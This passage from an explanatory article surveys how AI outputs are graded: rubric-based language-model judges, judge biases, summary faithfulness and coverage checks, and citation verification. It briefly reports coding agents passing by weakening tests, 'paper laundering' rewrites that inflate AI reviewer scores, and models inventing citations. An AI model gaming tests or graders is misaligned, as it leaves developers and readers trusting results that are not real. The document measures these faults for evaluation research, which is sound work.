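Doctors' own scores are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's early tests, answers that physicians wrote without help scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The outlet's later report, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, describes a similar result on HealthBench Professional, even for doctors with unlimited time and web access. The models' answers may have been better, but the scores alone can't show that. OpenAI cautioned about the first result that doctors don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, and a rubric with many positive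 criteria favours anyone who mentions more of the listed points.

### Do separate criteria beat an overall verdict?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares ways of using a rubric with a language-model grader. The simplest method gives the model the whole rubric at once and asks for a single score. Other methods split the grading into separate criteria and combine the results. The researchers measured error as the average gap between the grader's scores and experts' scores on four sets of tasks, expressed as a fraction of the scale. The table gives this error for a strong model, GPT-4.1, and a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

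| Task set | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (did a chatbot comply with a harmful request?) | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| PERSUADE (school essays) | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| BioTAQ (laboratory biology) | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| TwistDNA (ordering DNA through a supplier's software) | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

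The whole rubric did better in every comparison except the one using the weaker model on BioTAQ, where the marking guides list as many as 22 separate points. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble processing so many at once. Some of the gaps in the table are well within the margin of error.

For HarmBench and the essays, a language model split the experts' rubric into separate criteria, and the researchers tuned the weights on artificial examples. The poor results could come from a bad list of criteria as much as from adding up separate scores, so they are weaker support for Sadler's doubts about that method than they first seem.

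The report gives most prominence to the whole-rubric method cutting error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this was relative to weaker automatic graders. Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for each of two task sets. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and not significantly different on the biology. With so few people, this comparison is only a pilot, and it doesn't show that the model can replace an expert.

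Separate criteria did better in software. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a software project and writes a rubric for fixing a particular bug. The items cover whether the change stays within the right files, meets the request, avoids cheating (such as weakening the tests) and should run correctly. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, then reads each proposed fix (a patch) and marks every item without running the code.

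The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, so the researchers could compare rubric scores with the results of the hidden tests. They report an ROC-AUC of 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen patch that failed 88.6% of the time, counting ties as half. It doesn't mean the rubric's verdict is right 88.6% of the time. The two patches may also be for different bugs, which can make the comparison easier, since an easy bug tends to produce both more passes and higher scores.

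Choosing among patches for the same bug is a harder test. For each of the 500 bugs, a small model wrote 16 patches, and the researchers picked the one with the highest rubric score.

| How the patch is chosen | Bugs fixed, Qwen3-32B | Bugs fixed, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Overall verdict from a language-model judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Highest rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
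| With the hidden tests (the best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed about 60% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. It also beat the overall verdict, but the judge giving that verdict saw only the bug report and the patch, while the rubric's writer had explored the whole project. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the rubric's result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder when its writer had only the bug report. That would leave the rubric slightly behind the overall verdict for the first model and still ahead for the second.

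This helps explain why criteria did so much better here than in the RAND study. The rubric gave the grader information about the project that it otherwise lacked, just as Farrow and colleagues' most useful criteria supplied medical facts. Breaking up a rubric that a capable grader can already read adds no information, and the grader may miss how the parts fit together.

OpenAI's audit found that some of the hidden tests reject working fixes, so flawed tests probably account for some of the disagreement between rubric and tests. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They classed 54% of the objections based on the rubric as useful, such as that a patch hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. But GPT-5 did the classifying, and it had also marked the patches.

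### Order, length and a judge's own style

Dev and colleagues list order effects, length bias and self-preference among the known faults of language-model judges. An order effect occurs when a judge's preference between two answers depends on which comes first. Developers can detect it by presenting the pair again in reverse order. If the judge then prefers the other answer, its verdict came from the position, and the pair is best treated as a tie. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem.

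A rubric doesn't remove length bias, and it can reward length even when the judge has no such bias. Each extra point an answer mentions is another chance to meet a positive criterion, usually with no penalty. Padding may be less effective. Farrow and colleagues cite a study of HealthBench by Sharma (2026), in which irrelevant additions changed scores far less than reversing a sentence's meaning.

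Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family, is harder to isolate because that text may actually be better. Some recent evidence comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), in which language models rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. They used an AI-written review of each paper and ran no new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the new versions. Across four different instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

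Both rewriting models came from OpenAI's GPT family, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This is consistent with self-preference, but GPT reviewers might respond more to any polishing.

Baumann and colleagues call the procedure "paper laundering" and regard the changes as mostly stylistic, such as adding cautious words like "may" and emphatic ones like "robust". But some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The evidence that the papers hadn't improved is indirect, since it rests on an analysis of the changed wording, and clearer writing could explain part of the gain. Still, a reviewer who was judging the science should have marked the papers down for the unsupported interpretations.

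The same study shows that reliability does not guarantee validity. The scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. If a single human reviewer has the reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that reviewer's at only about 0.58, the square root of 0.34. The observed 0.15 is still far lower, although it is a rough estimate from only 60 papers. The AI reviewers evidently agree about something that human reviewers pay less attention to.

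### The halo effect in school writing

A halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression influences their score on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after seeing that ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry and technical skill were suspiciously similar. A grader using a rubric with ten criteria may therefore record the same overall judgement ten times.

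Humphry and Heldsinger found what looked like a strong halo effect in a statewide test of story writing in Western Australia. Markers tended to give a pupil the same level on every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger attributed much of this to the rubric's design. Like most school rubrics, it was a grid with the same number of levels for each criterion, but there is no reason to expect markers to distinguish as many levels of spelling as of plot. If a criterion has more levels than markers can tell apart, they have to rely on something else, such as the level they gave on the previous criterion or their impression of the whole story.

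The descriptions also overlapped. A story needed a beginning and a complication to reach the second level for form, and two or more connected ideas to reach the second level for organisation. Almost by definition, a story with a beginning and a complication has two connected ideas. When the researchers redesigned the rubric to give each criterion its own set of levels, the pattern weakened substantially.

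Yes-or-no criteria have no grid of levels, and a developer can have the judge assess each one separately, as Farrow and colleagues did. This keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time and may form the same impression of it. Criteria can still overlap, too. If the fever rubric had one criterion for advising fluids and another for preventing dehydration, a single sentence could earn points for both, and fluids would count for more than intended.

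### Comparing whole works

Comparative judgement does without separate criteria. Judges see two works side by side and choose the better one, and after many such choices a statistical model places all the works on one scale. In the usual model, work $i$ has an estimated quality $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats work $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

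A work one unit better than another should win about 73% of the time, and a work two units better about 88%. A hundred essays form 4,950 pairs, but judges need to see only some of them, because two essays that were never paired can still be compared through other essays that were paired with both.

The method suits experts who recognise quality more easily than they can describe it, and the raters of mathematical explanations reached consistent rankings with it. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in strictness. In Baumann and colleagues' study, GPT reviewers gave papers an average score of 7.3, Claude reviewers 6.1 and people 4.3, but a generous judge and a harsh one can still agree on which of two papers is better. On HealthBench the gain would be small, because differences in strictness between the physicians account for little of the variation.

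The main drawback of comparisons is that the results are relative. One of two bad summaries has to win, and the scale doesn't show whether any of the works is good enough to use. Dev and colleagues add that a comparison needs a second answer, which isn't always available. A comparison also gives the writer no list of what to fix. If judges all favor polished prose, that bias will affect comparisons as well as scores, so rewritten papers would probably beat the originals.

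Reading answers side by side could, however, expose some of the errors that rubrics miss. A judge who saw "every hour" beside "every four to six hours" would at least notice that the answers differ on the dose and could look up which is right. In practice, though, the judge usually has no correct version to compare with the dangerous answer.

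## What can be checked in a summary?

A summary comes with a source text to check it against, unlike a chatbot's medical advice. A reader can tell from the city's report on free buses alone that the 188-word summary misleads by leaving out the railway closure. But if the summary made 20 separate claims and the report supported all of them, most automatic checks would still score it highly.

### Length, format and shared words

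The simplest checks count words and paragraphs, and the bus summary passes them. They catch real faults, such as the extreme variation in length that *Not too long do read* (2025) reports in language models' very short summaries of scientific papers. But a word count doesn't use the source, so 188 words about a different report would also pass.

Another approach is to compare the summary with one that a person wrote, called the reference. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores that count the words the two have in common, and ROUGE was the usual automatic measure of summaries for many years. Its basic version is

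$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{match}(g)}{\sum_{R}\sum_{g \in R} \text{count}(g)}$$

where $R$ is a reference, $g$ is a run of $N$ consecutive words in it, count is how often that run occurs in the reference, and match is how many of those occurrences also turn up in the new summary. The score is therefore the share of the reference's wording that the summary reproduces.

Suppose the reference summary includes the sentence "Most new passengers came from a closed railway line". The false sentence "Few new passengers came from a closed railway line" matches eight of its nine words and seven of its eight word pairs, so it scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1 and 0.88 on ROUGE-2. A true paraphrase, "People whose train had stopped running made up the bulk of the rise", scores zero on both because it shares no words with the reference sentence.

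Omissions barely affect the score. If the reference has 180 words, leaving out that nine-word sentence lowers the score by at most 5 percentage points, and doesn't lower it at all if the reference's writer left out the closure too. ROUGE scores can expose a summary of the wrong document, but they don't show whether a summary of the right one is accurate. The metric also needs references that *ROUGE* describes as "ideal", and a new report usually has none.

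### Checking claim by claim

Newer checks compare the summary with the source itself. First, a language model splits the summary into single claims that make sense on their own. "The trial, which cost £2.4 million, reduced complaints" becomes "The free bus trial cost £2.4 million" and "Complaints fell during the free bus trial". A checker then reads each claim alongside the source, or the most relevant passages, and decides whether the source supports it. The score measures faithfulness:

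$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

The bus summary scores 20/20, or 1. Adding the railway closure would make it 21/21, which is also 1, so omitting it doesn't change the score. A writer could raise a weaker summary's score by deleting every claim that is hard to verify.

Splitting an answer into claims introduces few errors. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 were hard to interpret without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which applies the method to veterinary advice, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, but correcting them changed the scores by 0.006 on average.

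Checkers can wrongly accept a statement that has been split too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. But *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence, and can do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts on the parts are unreliable.

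The score also gives every claim equal weight. If the bus summary wrongly said that the report recommends extending the scheme, and its other 19 claims were right, it would still score 0.95. A stricter rule fails the whole summary if any claim is unsupported.

Faithfulness is also different from truth. If the summary added that the railway has since reopened, it would fail the check even if that were correct. A faithful summary may also repeat a mistake in the report. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a benchmark can use the single label "hallucination" for both unfaithful and untrue statements. In one of its tests, faithfulness-style labelling marked 52.9% of factually correct answers as hallucinated. Removing the extra detail from the answers reduced this to 23.2%.

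### How often are the checkers wrong?

The main public test of faithfulness checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a human verdict on whether a source supports it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best checkers reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

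A checker's average accuracy doesn't show how much its accuracy differs between supported and unsupported claims. Two commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a set of summaries makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. At those rates, a checker would catch 67 of the unsupported claims and miss 33. It would also flag 99 of the 900 supported claims, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

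At the same rates, the checker would raise about two false alarms among the bus summary's 20 supported claims. If errors on different claims are independent, the chance of no false alarm is $0.89^{20}$, or about 10%. The checker would therefore probably flag at least one supported claim and miss the summary's actual problem.

Combining checkers has helped only a little. GauntletScore, developed by Hobbs and Hinson's own company, asks two fast models questions about each claim and often asks a third, more expensive model too. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0%, compared with 79.6% for the third model alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

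Results also depend heavily on the test. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries on which earlier detectors had often disagreed, and the detectors it tested scored between 45% and 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84.0% on the same benchmark for a newer model with a different prompting method.

Some of the apparent errors are mistakes in the human verdicts. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and classed 117 as mislabelled and 159 as ambiguous, about 16% in total. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, the macro F1 of their top-ranked model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose from 76.0 to 86.0. However, they looked for bad labels only where at least one of four models disagreed with the human verdict. A wrong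 label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in, so the corrected scores may be too high.

People can also be too lenient. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that graders pass a summary when most of its sentences are right, even though the usual definition of faithfulness requires every sentence to be right. They had five language models judge each sentence separately and compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than the every-sentence rule, whichever model judged the sentences. Results on the other two were mixed.

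A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and confirmed errors in 61. When developers rank checkers by how often they agree with human verdicts like these, a checker scores lower for catching such errors.

### Finding what is missing

Checks for omissions measure coverage, the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. Someone first lists the facts a good summary should contain, often called content units. In the pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004, several people summarise the same source, and a fact counts for more if more of them included it.

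Suppose five people summarise the bus report and mention ten different facts between them. All five include the railway closure, so it has a weight of 5, and the ten weights add up to 30. The misleading summary includes the other nine facts, so it still gets a high score of 25/30, or 0.83. But the check also lists the railway closure as a missing fact, which is far more useful to the manager than the score.

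Questions can do the same job. A model tries to answer "Why did passenger numbers rise?" using only the summary, and a second step compares its answer with one based on the report. The bus summary fails this question. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions automatically from a map of a book's characters and events. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses key facts from 16 novels to produce 814 queries, then scores each answer for coverage and faithfulness. Generating questions automatically takes little effort, but a model that overlooks page 27 when it writes a summary may overlook it again when it writes the questions.

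The difficult part is deciding what belongs on the list, whichever form it takes. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital summaries, makes this a separate step. It uses past summaries by clinicians to estimate the probability that a clinician would include each sentence of a patient's record, and then checks whether the new summary contains it. This can work well for facts that clinicians routinely include, but a rare fact that matters only for one patient could get a low probability and be left off the list.

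Even when the fact is known, automatic checks can struggle to tell whether a summary includes it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried changing the source instead of searching the summary. In the bus report, for example, they might replace the closed railway line with a cancelled coach service. A language model then calculates how probable the unchanged summary is given each version of the report. The measure is

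$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

where $S$ is the summary, $X$ the original source, $X'$ the altered one, and $\ell$ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). A summary that mentions the railway becomes much less probable after the change, so $\Delta$ is large. For a summary that leaves it out, $\Delta$ should be close to zero.

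On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method reached an ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The researchers also tried ordinary methods, which read the summary and look for the fact, and the best of these reached 0.64. But much of the first method's signal came from the source's wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, its score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The models were also all fairly small, and a stronger one might find the fact just by reading the summary.

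Current models' summaries still seem to lack useful content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries by humans and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers for coherence.

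Several earlier studies had found models' summaries as good as human ones or better. Liu and colleagues suggest that fluent writing swayed graders who gave only an overall preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their study the human summaries also won 66% to 90% of comparisons based on overall rankings. A rating for informativeness also only roughly indicates omissions, since an informative summary can still leave out the main caveat.

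### Emphasis and overgeneralisation

The bus summary could include the railway closure and still mislead. If it opened with two paragraphs on the rise in passengers and mentioned the closure only in half a sentence at the end, every claim would be supported and no listed fact would be missing. Neither score depends on the order of the claims or how much space each one gets.

A summary could also make its source's claims too broad. If the source says "passenger numbers on the trial routes rose by 31%", the summary "Free buses attract new passengers" extends one city's result to every city. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many of its members it applied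 to ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

Models varied greatly in how often their summaries overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy didn't help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did when the prompt simply asked for a summary, and 80 did when it told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

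Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalisation, that odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had overgeneralised least on the abstracts.

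Not every change the researchers counted is a fault. Putting a result in the present tense can be harmless, and they didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. But anyone who asks for a summary of a study presumably wants to know what it found, and dropping "in 112 men under 50" from a summary of a drug trial could affect how a doctor treats a patient.

An overgeneralisation, unlike an omission, appears in the summary's text, so a strict enough claim check could catch it. But it is doubtful that language models are strict enough. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that they rated broad scientific statements more favourably than either laypeople or scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science while people disliked them. A check that relies on such a model may therefore pass overgeneralisations.

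### Summaries of whole books

A person can read a forty-page report in an hour or two and check its summary properly. A novel takes many hours to read, so checking its summary can take more effort than the summary justifies. BooookScore, an automatic measure from 2023, avoids this problem by scoring only coherence, which a judge can assess without reading the book. A well-organised summary would therefore get a high score even if the events it described weren't in the book.

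Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, reduced the cost by hiring people to check summaries of recent novels they had already read for pleasure. These readers judged 3,158 claims from 130 summaries of 26 books. Checking the five summaries of one book still took about 11 hours and cost $200. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and the researchers sorted these comments by type of complaint.

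| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for overemphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 30.8% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 46.2% |

The most faithful model still left out something important in about half of its summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally faithful, but readers complained about omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which received the longest stretches of text at once, also tended to focus on a book's ending and neglect its beginning. These models are now old. The complaints also came from free-form comments, so readers may not have mentioned every omission.

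Kim and colleagues tried to automate the claim checks on seven of the books. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book for every claim and reached an F1 score of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo, given a few relevant passages instead, scored 0.25. About half of the unfaithful claims in the full collection required indirect reasoning to refute, so no single passage was enough to disprove them, and one reader remarked that the only proper citation for some claims would be the whole book.

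Newer models do better, though differences between the tests make them hard to compare directly. *LongNovel* (2026) asks a model whether a summary contains serious errors, using passages from novels of up to about 100,000 tokens. At that length, the commercial models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.83 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With only 100 summaries at that length, the margin of error on the top score runs from 0.75 to 0.90. Language models planted many of the errors, so the scores may not hold for errors that occur naturally.

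*CLIPPER* (2025) guards against lucky guesses by pairing each true claim about a book with a similar false one. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

A model may have seen famous books, and other people's summaries of them, during training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from memory with ones they wrote from the full text. The judges, also language models, usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works they often preferred the ones from memory. A good summary of *Hamlet* is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarise an unfamiliar play.

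### Summarising in stages

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided the task so that people could check summaries without reading the whole book. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. At each stage, a grader only had to compare a summary with the short text it came from. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

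Suppose the same method divides the bus report into ten sections of four pages. A grader checking the summary of pages 25 to 28 can easily see whether it mentions the railway closure. But in a section about passenger surveys, the closure may look too minor to include. At the next stage, the grader sees only the ten section summaries and cannot tell that anything is missing. The final summary can mislead even if every stage passes its check, because a fact's importance may be clear only from the whole report.

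Kim and colleagues produced the summaries in FABLES in stages. Readers complained about the order of events in 46% to 62% of summaries by the three models that were given books in small pieces, compared with 33% to 36% for the two that were given much longer pieces. Those two were also stronger models in general, so the length of the pieces may not be the only cause of the difference.

When a model summarizes a book in stages, *VeriTrail* (2025) uses the intermediate summaries to trace unsupported claims. It produced new staged summaries of 22 of the FABLES books with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and 14% of the claims lacked full support. If a claim is right in the section summaries but wrong in the final summary, the error arose during merging, so a developer knows which step to fix.

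Checking a summary piece by piece can also multiply errors. *LongNovel* includes a method that matches small pieces of a summary with passages from the novel and passes the summary only if every piece passes. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.68 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. Because a single false alarm fails the whole summary, a small error rate on each piece becomes a large one overall, as with the 20 claims in the bus summary.

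### Critiques for a human grader

A model can also help by pointing out possible faults and leaving the verdict to a person. For the bus summary, a useful critique would be "doesn't mention that a railway closure explains most of the rise". A person would have to read forty pages carefully to find that fault, but can confirm it in a minute once the model points it out.

OpenAI tested this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Graders who saw a model's critiques found more faults of every kind and at every level of severity, though most of the additional faults were minor. They also gave the answers lower ratings. The biggest increase was in coverage problems, which claim-by-claim checks miss.

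Graders saved no time because they wrote more critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or the graders accepted them too readily. Finding more faults also doesn't show that the final ratings were more accurate.

Seo and colleagues used a similar division of labour to find bad labels in their benchmarks. Models flagged 344 of the 1,749 examples and explained why they disagreed with the human verdict, and people then reviewed each explanation. The reviewers found a wrong or ambiguous label in 276 of the 344, about 80%, while checking less than a fifth of the data. Each review still took about four minutes, and two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. Reviewers also read the model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed some of their verdicts.

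## What can be checked in a literature review?

A literature review reports what published research has found about a question. Its writer has to find the sources, so it can fail in ways that a summary of one document can't. For example, a review of a blood-pressure drug might leave out a large trial that found kidney damage. A pharmacist who asked for the review would need to know whether the cited trials exist, whether each one supports the sentence that cites it, whether the writer found all the trials that matter, and whether the writer weighed them properly.

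Programs can largely settle whether the works cited in a literature review exist and whether they support the text. They can detect missing trials only by comparing the review with an existing list, and they can do very little to check how the review weighs the evidence. A long list of references can give the impression that a review passes all four checks.

### Does the cited work exist?

Language models sometimes invent references, with plausible titles, journals and authors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The obvious check is to look up each title in a database.

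In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched two large scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and matched 95.1% of them. Many of the others were to non-academic sources, such as news articles, or had titles that the software had copied wrongly from the page. Further cleaning reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and the researchers looked for those references in Google Scholar.

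Some real references failed to match even before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level, and didn't label individual references as invented. By August 2025, the rise was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. In three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), it was 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

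A study in *The Lancet*, described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), gives much lower figures, with a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven papers. The two methods may err in opposite directions. Measuring the rise in unmatched titles could count real works that the databases haven't indexed yet, though Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. Counting identified fabrications misses those that go undetected. Both studies show a steep increase.

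Smaller, narrower studies also found increases. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines computing-education papers, confirmed 30 of 464 candidate references as invented after a conservative check by hand. The number at one annual conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the latest event. Peer review doesn't catch many invented references. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

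A citation check has to compare the cited title with the title of the linked article, because an invented citation can include a working link. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o, now an old model, invented 35 of 176 citations and gave a DOI (a permanent identifier for an article) for 33 of them. Of those DOIs, 21 worked but led to unrelated articles.

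Deep research agents are language models that search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. They often cite web pages instead of articles. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. But the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely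 blocked.

A lookup also passes real works that are unrelated to the subject. According to *BizSage* (2026), which compares a business research system with its rivals, about 40% of one rival's valid citations came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system produced that figure, so it needs some caution. Detecting such citations requires checking the content of the cited work.

### Does it support the sentence?

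Checking whether sources support a review's claims is much like checking a summary claim by claim, except that the program also has to fetch each source and decide which sentences the writer meant it to support. One citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tell human annotators to also look for a sentence's citations in earlier paragraphs and in the source list at the end. Downloads can fail, and *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its grader, a language model, not to treat a failed download as a factual error. It also instructs the grader to mark a claim as partly supported if the evidence covers only part of it.

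Two scores describe the result:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations support}}{\text{all sentences that need support}}$$

Suppose the pharmacist's review has a paragraph of ten sentences, all of which make claims that need a source.

| Sentences | What they cite | Citations | Citations that support the sentence | Supported sentences |
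|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | one trial each, which found what the sentence says | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | a real trial that measured something else | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | an article that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–10 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Citation precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and citation recall is 6/10, or 0.6. If the writer deletes the two bad citations but keeps the sentences, precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 0.6. If the writer deletes sentences 7 to 10, both scores are 1. The missing kidney trial affects neither score.

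Measuring only citation accuracy favours a writer who cites very little. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% accuracy for Google's Gemini research agent, with 111 citations, and 90% for Perplexity's, with only 31. FACT, a citation test described in *FS-Researcher* (2026), measures both citation accuracy and the average number of supported citations.

Newer models did worse on a stricter test. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgements. The table shows six of the models.

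| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

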